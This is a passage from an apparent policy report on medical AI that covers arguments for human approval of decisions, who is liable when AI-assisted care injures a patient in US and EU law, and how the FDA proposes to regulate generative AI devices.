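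*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) makes a deeper objection based on trust, drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom another person's suffering makes a direct moral demand on us. On this view, software can process signs of suffering but cannot receive them as a demand, so the patient has nobody to trust with their vulnerability. This is a good reason for a person to deliver a cancer diagnosis, but a much weaker reason for a doctor to sign a repeat prescription for a patient who feels well and may never have met that doctor.

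Patients' use of chatbots gives only limited evidence of what they want. About one in three Americans now use AI chatbots to interpret symptoms and direct their care, twice as many as a year earlier, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, but many may be using whatever they can get or afford. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight may still want a doctor to decide on chemotherapy, and may expect compensation if the chatbot's advice causes harm.

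A survey would need to ask patients separately whether a clinician should check each decision, whether they should be able to speak to one on request, and who should respond if something went wrong. Asking only whether they want "a human involved" would combine these preferences. Patients' answers would probably vary with the stakes and with the wait for an appointment.

### Answering for a decision and approving it

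Arguments for human responsibility often merge the claim that someone must answer for every outcome with the claim that someone must approve every decision. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a review of AI in gastroenterology, states the usual professional view that responsibility for care stays with health professionals and the institutions that use AI. This view supports the first claim but doesn't settle whether someone must approve every decision.

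The arguments about blame, explanation, apology and discipline all support the first claim. If an AI system injures a patient and every organisation involved can say the matter is not its concern, the patient has been wronged a second time. Better software would make such injuries rarer but would not change what anyone is owed when they occur.

The second claim depends much more on circumstances. Requiring approval is worthwhile if the reviewer catches enough serious errors to justify the delay, the cost and any new mistakes the review introduces. Some decisions may call for a person even if the software is more accurate. Few people would say this of a routine prescription renewal, but a decision to stop life-prolonging treatment depends on what the patient values, and the patient or family should be able to discuss it with someone who can change the plan.

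To answer for an AI system's decisions without approving each one, a person or body must know how the system performs, have the power to stop it, be easy for patients to reach, and still exist when a complaint arrives. A start-up that could close next year is poorly suited to this role unless an insurer or health service backs it.

### When the alternative is no care at all

The best argument against compulsory approval is that it can deny care to people who have no clinician. Matthias noted this problem in 2004. Developers intended the lung-cancer software for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas, so requiring a pathologist to verify each result would defeat its purpose.

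Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician in California, argues in the Los Angeles Times that most Americans are choosing between "AI and nothing", not between AI and a trusted family doctor. Zikry describes people who run out of essential medicines and cannot get refills, a diabetic patient who has gone months without seeing a specialist, and urinary infections that spread to the kidneys because they were not treated promptly. Zikry works for a company that provides care using AI, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the harm from untreated illness is real.

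A simple calculation shows when the argument succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people need a prescription renewed. Serious harm follows in 2% of those who go without and in 10% of those who receive a wrong renewal. A clinician would catch 60% of the software's errors, but there are too few clinicians to see everyone. The figures are invented, and the result depends on the software's error rate:

| Renewals the AI gets wrong | Compulsory approval does more harm than good if this share of patients would go without |
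|---|---|
| 1% | More than about 3% |
| 5% | More than about 17% |
| 10% | More than about 38% |

In the first row, AI alone causes one serious harm per 1,000 patients, and AI with a clinician causes 0.4. The clinician's approval prevents 0.6 harms, but leaving 30 people untreated also causes 0.6 (30 × 2%). When the software is fairly accurate, the harm from even a small shortage of clinicians can outweigh the benefit of their review.

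Defenders of approval can reply that governments could reduce the shortage by training more nurses, letting pharmacists renew common prescriptions or paying doctors to work in neglected areas. If a government accepts software as a substitute, it may never take these steps, and poorer patients will have only AI while wealthier ones also have a doctor. Zikry's own examples suggest another option. People in many countries can buy treatments for cold sores and yeast infections without a prescription, so some drugs may not need approval from either a doctor or an AI system.

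An error may also do more damage where clinicians are scarce. A false alarm for lung cancer is frightening in a city, but another test can soon correct it. In a village with no pathologist, the patient may sell property to pay for travel to hospital, or begin treatment for a disease they do not have. The 10% in the calculation could therefore be too low where the shortage is worst.

These replies limit the access argument but do not defeat it. A doctor who will finish training in eight years cannot help a patient whose tablets run out on Friday. The argument is strongest when treatment is low-risk and easy to reverse, and while patients would otherwise go without it. It does not support replacing clinicians to save money in a hospital that already has enough of them.

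People remain answerable for the results of using AI in medicine. Zikry calls for a clear path to accountability when AI harms a patient. People with no doctor of their own need that path most, because they have nobody to notice the mistake or help them complain.

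## Who is liable when medical AI harms a patient?

A patient who wants compensation usually has to name a defendant, prove that the defendant's conduct or product fell short, and prove that this caused the injury. Suppose a 60-year-old woman slips on ice and goes to a US emergency department with a headache. A brain scan shows a thin layer of blood under the skull. The hospital's AI, which flags urgent scans, does not flag this one. The radiologist also misses the bleed and reports the scan as normal, so the hospital sends her home. The next morning she cannot speak or move her right arm, and she never fully recovers.

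She can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the software's developer in one lawsuit, but she has to prove something different against each.

| Claim against | What she must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and earlier treatment would probably have prevented the disability | The bleed was too faint, or the disability would probably have happened anyway |
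| Hospital, for its staff | The radiologist was negligent and worked for the hospital | The radiologist was not negligent, or was an independent contractor |
| Hospital, for its own conduct | It chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly, and this led to the injury | Reasonable checks would not have revealed the problem |
| Developer | A defect in the software or its warnings led to the injury | The software worked as well as could reasonably be expected, and the developer had disclosed its limits |

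### The radiologist and the hospital

The claim against the radiologist is for ordinary negligence. Expert witnesses look at the scan and say whether a competent radiologist would have spotted the bleed. They already know it is there, which makes it easier to see. The AI's failure to flag the bleed can help either side. The radiologist's lawyer will say that even the software did not detect the bleed, so it must have been subtle. The patient's lawyer will say that the radiologist trusted the software and stopped looking, and may have a record showing that the scan was open for only 20 seconds.

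She also has to prove causation. Suppose 30 in 100 patients with such a bleed are left disabled after prompt treatment, and 70 in 100 after a day's delay. Of those 70, the delay accounts for 40, or 57%. Courts generally ask whether negligence more likely than not caused the harm, so she would succeed. If prompt treatment still left 40 in 100 disabled, the delay would account for only 30 of the 70, or 43%, and she could lose the whole claim. Some US states soften this rule by letting patients claim for a lost chance of recovery.

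If the radiologist was negligent, a hospital that employs the radiologist is usually liable too. Many US hospitals instead contract with independent radiology groups, which gives the hospitals a possible defence.

The hospital may also have been negligent itself. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) lists validating AI tools, training staff and auditing results among a hospital's duties. Suppose the software scores each scan from 0 to 100 and flags those above 60, but the hospital raised the threshold to 80 because staff complained about false alarms. The woman's scan scored 72. If nobody checked how many bleeds the new threshold would miss, she has a good claim. If the hospital did check, and found that fewer false alarms helped radiologists reach urgent scans sooner, its decision may have been reasonable even though it harmed her.

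### The developer

Product liability concerns defects in the product, although some US states' tests for a defective design or warning are close to tests of whether the manufacturer was careless. A patient may first have to show that the software counts as a product. McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software supplied as an online service has typically faced less liability than physical products.

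The missed bleed does not prove a defect, because software that finds 95 of every 100 bleeds will miss five even when it works as designed. In many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. This is easier to show for software than for a drug, because an expert can run the same scan through another version and see whether it flags the bleed. But the comparison is useful only if somebody kept the original version and its settings.

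She must also show that a flag would have made a difference. The developer may argue that the radiologist would have dismissed it. She can partly rebut this with the Nottingham mammography experiment described earlier, in which readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is expected to use the information on the patient's behalf. If the manual says the software often misses thin bleeds, the developer can argue that the radiologist should have taken extra care. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, wants clearer labels on AI devices, but Medical Economics points out that the doctrine would still leave much of the risk with physicians.

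Manufacturers of medical devices do face product liability claims. After Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because their foam was breaking down, patients sued the company for defective design and failure to warn, even though doctors had recommended the machines. A flaw in an AI model that reads most scans correctly is much harder to show a jury than foam that is breaking down.

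### What the Alabama court decided

Developers often write into their contracts that doctors make the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that such a clause is why a developer escaped liability for a death in Alabama. The Alabama Supreme Court's judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023) is more complicated than that, and it concerned screening software with fixed protocols, which the court did not describe as AI.

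Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December. The clinic used a programme of up to 31 tests designed by HeartWise, a company in Texas. Clinic staff took the measurements, and HeartWise entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. Sampson died 17 days later of an irregular heartbeat caused by a congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson's death.

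His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for wrongful death. A lower court ruled for all of them without a trial. On appeal, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons:

- The licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software, and she had neither alleged nor shown that it failed at either.
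- She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but her complaint did not say so and her experts did not testify to it. Her cardiologist said the programme was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.
- The failures she did allege, such as not diagnosing the heart condition, were failures of medical care. Alabama's malpractice statute governs those, and both sides agreed that it did not apply to HeartWise.

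The court revived her fraud claim against HeartWise because a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to have the tests. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, but on procedural grounds, because the clinic and doctors had never asked the lower court to dismiss those claims. The court did not decide whether anyone was at fault for the death.

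The licence helped HeartWise, but it was not a complete defence. If the software had labelled an abnormal measurement as normal, the company would have been responsible for that error. The woman with the missed bleed should therefore claim from the outset that the software was defective, and hire an expert who has tested it. She should also keep the developer's advertisements, because a company that promises hospitals its product will catch what radiologists miss may struggle to persuade a jury that the product was only a minor aid.

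### When ignoring good advice is safer

The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that the law can discourage doctors from following AI even when the AI is right. Suppose doctors normally prescribe 10 mg of a drug, and an AI system recommends 15 mg for one patient.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives the standard 10 mg | Patient is harmed, but the doctor is probably not liable | No harm |
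| Doctor gives the recommended 15 mg | No harm | Patient is harmed, and the doctor is probably liable |

Doctors who follow the standard of care are usually safe in court, even if the AI's advice would have been better. Departing from it for the patient's benefit puts them at personal risk. The cautious course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes the advice that could improve care the most. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* includes a call for physicians to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it.

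This protection may weaken as AI becomes part of ordinary practice. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US judges, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Medical Economics describes it as a shift from strict reliance on customary practice to a standard of reasonable care, which lets courts consider evidence-based guidelines even where common practice lags behind them. If good trials showed that the 15 mg recommendation was better, a doctor who gave 10 mg would have a weaker defence in saying that other doctors do the same.

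David Simon, a law professor quoted in the same article, expects AI to change the standard gradually and in some specialties before others. The change could be hard on small clinics if courts expect them to own tools that only large hospitals can afford. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, says that not using AI could be seen as negligent.

If the AI had flagged the woman's bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, her case would look stronger, but the flag would not by itself prove negligence. Simon thinks a court should admit an AI output as evidence of the standard of care only if using the AI is the standard. He also says people are very sceptical of machine diagnoses, so a jury might sympathise with a radiologist who disagreed with one. A note written at the time, explaining why the radiologist thought the flag was a false alarm, would probably help the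 defence more than either argument.

### What changes without the radiologist

Now suppose the hospital lets the software clear low-scoring scans without anyone reading them. The woman has no radiologist to sue, and there is no radiologist's mistake for which the hospital could be liable. Because software is not an employee, her claims must concern the hospital's decision to rely on it and the software itself.

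Some of the developer's defences weaken. The learned intermediary doctrine fits poorly because no doctor stood between the product and the patient. A contract saying that a physician makes the final decision would also offer less protection, because it would contradict how the hospital used the product. But if the hospital was ignoring the developer's instructions, it would probably bear more of the blame.

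Yet she could have no claim at all. Suppose radiologists miss five in every 100 such bleeds, two of them through negligence, while the software misses only three. All three are faint bleeds that no available software could have found, and the developer disclosed this limit. The hospital acted reasonably in choosing software that outperforms its radiologists, and the software is not defective. Fewer patients are injured, but none of the three can win compensation, whereas two of the five could have. Good software can therefore create a gap in legal liability like the gap in moral blame discussed earlier.

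A court or legislature could close the gap by making the hospital or developer pay regardless of fault, and at least one developer has accepted liability for its autonomous device. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, offers a more flexible principle in a framework for AI agents released in October 2026. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The nonbinding framework is a sensible way for a hospital and developer to divide responsibility beforehand, but an injured patient would find it hard to establish who controlled what.

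### Europe makes the developer easier to sue

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It explicitly treats software as a product, and the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

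The patient must still prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is likely to be right. In the brain-scan case, the woman might then not have to explain how a neural network missed the bleed.

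The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so older rules will still govern much of the software that hospitals already use. It doesn't make claims against doctors and hospitals easier, because those depend on each country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but later withdrew it. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the developer for a defect than the hospital for choosing a bad threshold.

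Some of these cases could depend on hospitals' records. Cognizant notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Patients often take longer than that to find out what went wrong, so a hospital that deletes its logs as soon as the law allows could destroy the best evidence for either side.

### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

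In 2023 the AMA wanted physicians' liability for AI to be limited and to follow existing malpractice law (HIT Consultant, 2023). It now wants new legislation. On 29 October 2026 it published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA worries that physicians will be blamed for systems they cannot adequately oversee or overrule, and that patients may be unable to recover damages for defective or badly implemented AI, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026).

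The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. Its main demands are:

- protection for physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended
- protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation
- liability for the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product harms a patient
- liability for hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular AI product, if that product makes a harmful error
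- compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and disclosure of their products' limits and performance

Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describes these policies. The case for them is strongest when a doctor had no way to detect the error, because holding that doctor liable would not make the next recommendation safer. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot check.

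The AMA represents physicians, however, and its first two demands could protect them too much. The radiologist in the brain-scan case used the software as intended but also looked at the scan and missed the bleed. If using the software as intended is a complete defence, the woman loses a claim she would have had without the AI. If doctors are also protected when they reject a correct warning, neither following nor ignoring the AI could count as negligence, however little thought they gave the decision. A narrower rule could protect doctors from AI errors they had no reasonable chance of catching and leave them liable for their own reading of the scan.

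Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their AI systems perform, because hospitals say they cannot see inside the systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring requirements for products already on the market if those requirements add burdens regardless of actual risk. Each position is reasonable on its own terms, but together they could leave nobody monitoring the software after a hospital installs it. Developers and hospitals need each other's help, because the developer can fix the model but usually only the hospital knows, for example, which patients turned out to have a bleed.

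### What Congress has proposed

Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act on the same day as the AMA's issue brief. The draft would convene a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability among providers, facilities, insurers, developers and others, according to Mintz, but would not itself settle who pays. Most of the draft concerns other matters, such as which health software the FDA oversees and how health programmes would pay for AI tools, as ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes.

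A meeting may seem a small step, since Cassidy had already raised the question in an earlier white paper. As quoted in an article published by AAPM, an association of medical physicists, the paper said that a predictable framework "requires determining where liability lies", without saying where it should lie. Cassidy is leaving the Senate at the end of 2026, so someone else would have to take up the draft.

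Other proposals in Congress are bolder but cover AI in general. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would let people sue developers for negligence, breach of warranty or strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. A hospital that substantially modified a product would count as a developer. If a developer and a hospital both contributed to the harm, the patient could collect the full amount from either. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, adds that contract terms would be unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat released another draft in October 2026, aimed at making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

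The no-fault fund discussed earlier would avoid most of these disputes, because the patient would only have to show that AI-assisted care injured her. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries this way, and the United States compensates vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. If AI read ten million scans a year and seriously injured 100 patients, paying each patient $500,000 would cost $5 a scan, plus administration.

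The fund would help the woman whose bleed no available software could have found, but deciding which injuries count would be difficult. Her bleed caused the disability, and the AI only failed to prevent it. Officials would still need to estimate whether earlier treatment would have helped, so the fund would not end disputes about causation.

### Does liability prevent harm or only move its cost?

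There is little direct evidence from AI cases. Srivastava told Medical Economics in October 2025 that no documented US malpractice case had yet centred on AI. Uncertainty about liability has not kept doctors from using AI. In the American Medical Association's annual survey (*AMA*, 2026), 81% of physicians said they used it professionally, up from 38% in 2023. But the most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes, and physicians ranked clear liability rules first among regulatory measures that would increase their trust. Fear of lawsuits may therefore affect which tasks doctors give to AI more than whether they use it.

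In theory, liability prevents harm when the party that pays can also make care safer. Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on extra testing that would prevent ten injuries, each costing the patient $500,000. The testing is worth doing because it would prevent $5 million of harm. But if only one in five injured patients wins compensation from the developer, the testing saves the developer $1 million, and the developer has no financial reason to do it. The developer would have to pay for at least 60% of the harm to recover the cost of the testing.

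Many injured patients may never file a claim because they do not know that AI was involved. Gerke says that in most cases, current US consent law does not require doctors to disclose their use of AI. A patient who was told only that "the scan was normal" may sue the radiologist but not the developer.

Contracts can further weaken a vendor's incentive to make its software safer. Under an indemnification clause, a hospital may agree to repay a vendor for any damages the vendor owes to patients. The patient receives the same amount, but the hospital pays, and it cannot rewrite the software. The AMA's framework targets these clauses, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026). Restricting them would probably improve safety more than formally shifting liability from doctors to vendors, because vendors could otherwise use contracts to shift it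 back.

Insurance also spreads the cost of harm, but it can preserve the incentive to prevent it. Some US insurers offer add-ons for practices that rely heavily on AI. These often cover only FDA-approved uses and exclude experimental features. European insurers have begun to set higher deductibles or lower coverage limits for tools that are unvalidated or used outside their approved purpose. A hospital that has to pay more to insure an untested tool has a reason to test it before any patient is hurt. The Doctors Company, by contrast, has no exclusion for AI. This is reassuring for its doctors, but a policy that charges the same regardless of software quality gives them no reason to choose better software.

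A no-fault fund involves the same choice. If every developer pays $5 a scan, companies with safer products subsidise those with more dangerous ones. Charging more to companies whose products cause more injuries would restore the incentive to make them safer, but the fund would need accurate records of which product each hospital used and how it failed.

Liability can also encourage developers to accept too many false alarms. A missed bleed may cost a developer millions, while a false alarm rarely leads to a lawsuit, even if it delays care for other patients, so the developer could protect itself by flagging far more scans. If this caught one more bleed in every 1,000 scans but added 50 false alarms, radiologists would spend time on 50 scans that showed no bleed while other patients waited, and might start to ignore the flags.

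## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Regulators try to prevent the injuries that lead to lawsuits. In most countries they work through two separate systems, one that approves medical products and one that licenses the people who use them. Legislators designed both on the assumption that a clinician would decide how to use a product for each patient. Neither system fully covers software that diagnoses or prescribes by itself, because it is a product that does a clinician's job.

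### Which software needs the FDA's permission?

The FDA regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must work with ordinary medical information, not images or signals such as heart tracings. It must make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one independently, without relying mainly on the software.

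The FDA explained how it applies these conditions in guidance issued in January 2026. It considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces and directs it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The guidance is somewhat looser than the 2022 version, in which the FDA expected software to give a list of options. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate.

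Small changes to the software that renews blood-pressure prescriptions would move it across this boundary:

| What the software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Shows a clinician its suggestion, with the readings, potassium result and guideline behind it | Not a device |
| Shows a clinician the same suggestion without its basis | Device |
| Tells the patient whether to keep taking the drug | Device |
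| Sends the renewal to the pharmacy | Device |

The first and last versions could use the same algorithm and make the same mistakes, but only the last needs the FDA's permission. A developer can therefore avoid paying for FDA review by leaving the final click to a clinician. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

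This incentive makes sense if clinicians catch the software's errors. But the law requires only that a clinician be able to review the recommendation, not that they have time to do it. The clinician in the earlier example who approves 400 renewals a day could keep a product outside device regulation while missing many of its mistakes. A developer with excellent evidence that its software is safe without clinician review faces a stricter process than a competitor with no evidence and a nominal reviewer.

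### How the FDA might grade risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content, such as text or images, modelled on the data it learned from. The agency suggests placing each device function on two axes.

The first axis is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A score for the risk of future heart disease belongs in the first. The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it.

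| Function | Independence | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs an action | High, because the patient may be having a heart attack |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Fully autonomous | Lower, because most errors would cause mild or treatable harm |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Fully autonomous | Severe, because the drug can cause fatal bleeding |

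The second axis keeps the FDA from treating all autonomous software alike. Advice about chest pain could plausibly need more evidence than an autonomous strep prescription, even though the patient still has to act on the advice. Renewing a stable blood-pressure prescription would also be fully autonomous. Its consequences would fall between those of the strep and stroke examples, depending largely on whether the patient has a potassium test booked.

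The FDA would judge software by what it does in practice. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. A chatbot can start with general information and end by telling someone what to do, so testers would have to follow whole conversations. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a fault, as would sending too few. The FDA may rate software for patients as riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

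*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to ISO 14971, an international standard for device safety that weighs the probability of harm against its severity. It explains that a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm as autonomy rises, because oversight falls. That is usually true, but it depends on how well people review the outputs. In the earlier example, reviewers added more errors than they removed once the software's error rate fell below 6.25%. Moving a product with an error rate below that level from "supervised" to "autonomous" would raise its place on the FDA's grid while reducing the number of errors.

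### An exam, then supervised practice

The paper bases its approach to testing on medical training. Doctors take exams that sample what they know, since nobody could test them on every possible patient. They then work under supervision before they practise alone.

The exam for software is called benchmarking. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten elements from the paper. They include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Software that plans and carries out several steps would also have to detect when one of its tools failed, and stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible. Developers would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the language model inside it.

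The second stage, **clinical confirmation**, could take five forms. In rising order of rigour, they are:

- running the software on past patients' records
- running it silently alongside real care
- having it talk to actors playing patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers on real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

Not every product would need a prospective study. The gap between models' exam scores and their users' decisions in the Oxford experiment shows why the second stage matters. But past records and silent running can't show whether people will understand the software's advice, and simulated patients did better in that experiment than real participants. Makers of a product for the public should therefore have to show that members of the public use it successfully.

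Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing software with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard could suit a clinic that would otherwise have an average clinician, but it would be too low for software that replaces a specialist. Software could also meet this standard on average while making rare errors that almost no clinician would make.

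### Would monitoring make up for less testing?

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance as the patient population or software changes.

Innolitics argues strongly for accepting less testing before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. A study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues after the software changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

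Monitoring after release may catch dangerous errors too late for many patients. Suppose a developer tests its software on 300 cases and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, there is still a 22% chance of that result (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). If 10,000 patients then use the product in its first month, about 50 will receive dangerous advice. An audit of a random 5% would contain two or three of those errors, enough for careful reviewers to raise the alarm, but most of the 50 patients would already have acted on the advice. Starting with 500 patients would reduce the expected number of dangerous errors to two or three. The FDA could therefore reduce this risk by limiting how many patients a new product reaches until monitoring has produced results.

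Monitoring also has to detect changes that the device company did not make. Many products run on a language model from another company, which may update it without warning. One option in the paper is for the model's developer to give the FDA a confidential file on the model's training data, known failures and planned updates. Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for medical use. The device company would still have to prove that its product was safe.

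A company can already submit a plan for foreseeable changes with its original application, and then make those changes without a new application. Hall Render points out that generative AI may change in ways that are hard to specify in advance. A company could describe how it will retest an updated model, but not exactly how the update will behave.

### A discussion paper, not a policy

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. On its page for the paper, the agency states that the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy changes and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out these ideas. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance". That could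 be years away, since Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

Patients, health care providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments by the October deadline (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). AdvaMed, as noted earlier, opposes a change of approach.

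Similar divisions had appeared in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting once products are on sale, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, and companies opposed new universal requirements.

Some people outside the industry think the FDA should go further. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the attention to monitoring because current standards are "looser than they should be". She thinks vendors should keep their products working well but says they do not always do so. That is a serious problem for the proposed exchange, which would rely on better monitoring than some vendors now provide. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots even when companies do not market them for health.

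Device lawyers and consultants complain more about what the paper leaves out. Covington notes that it does not specify which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the FDA's three existing risk classes. Lenz objects that companies need a way to decide what a generative device should achieve before they can set a pass mark. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will accept monitoring in place of testing, because the agency has offered similar trade-offs before and been reluctant to make them. A company can therefore place its product on the grid without learning what study to run.

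### Has the FDA authorised any generative AI?

The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive after the paper appeared that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. However, according to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc in December 2025 that uses a language model to talk to patients under a clinician's supervision. The device makes medical decisions using fixed rules, so the model's role is narrow. Whether it counts as a "generative AI device" depends on whether the term covers any device containing a language model or only those in which the model does the clinical work.

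Two systems that draft reports on chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in 2026. The designation gives a company more help during development and review, but does not permit it to sell the device. A radiologist would review the drafts from both systems.

Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA may agree not to enforce its requirement that devices be authorised before marketing. It may also relax other rules, possibly including its own rules on informed consent and ethics review. Companies must offer the devices through a new Medicare payment model that rewards better results in chronic conditions. The device must not pose a potentially serious risk, a clinician must supervise the treatment, and the FDA expects the company to collect data and eventually apply for authorisation. The agency plans to select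 up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists Dexcom, SonderMind, Limbic and Cadence Solutions as the first four participants. Cadence's product resembles the blood-pressure renewal example because it helps doctors and specialist nurses adjust patients' medication. Limbic's product, Unpacked, goes furthest in letting generative AI deliver care. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that an AI voice agent conducts 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, and a clinician oversees the treatment. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* says Unpacked appears to be the first generative device to do substantial clinical work in the United States under such an arrangement.

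TEMPO relaxes the rules for products but keeps a clinician involved, whereas Utah's prescribing waivers relax the rules about who must make a clinical decision.

### Europe requires oversight but not approval of every decision

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions normally falls in class IIa or higher, class IIa being the second lowest of four risk classes. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale. Keeping a clinician in the process may reduce the risk, but it does not exempt the software from these rules.

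The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

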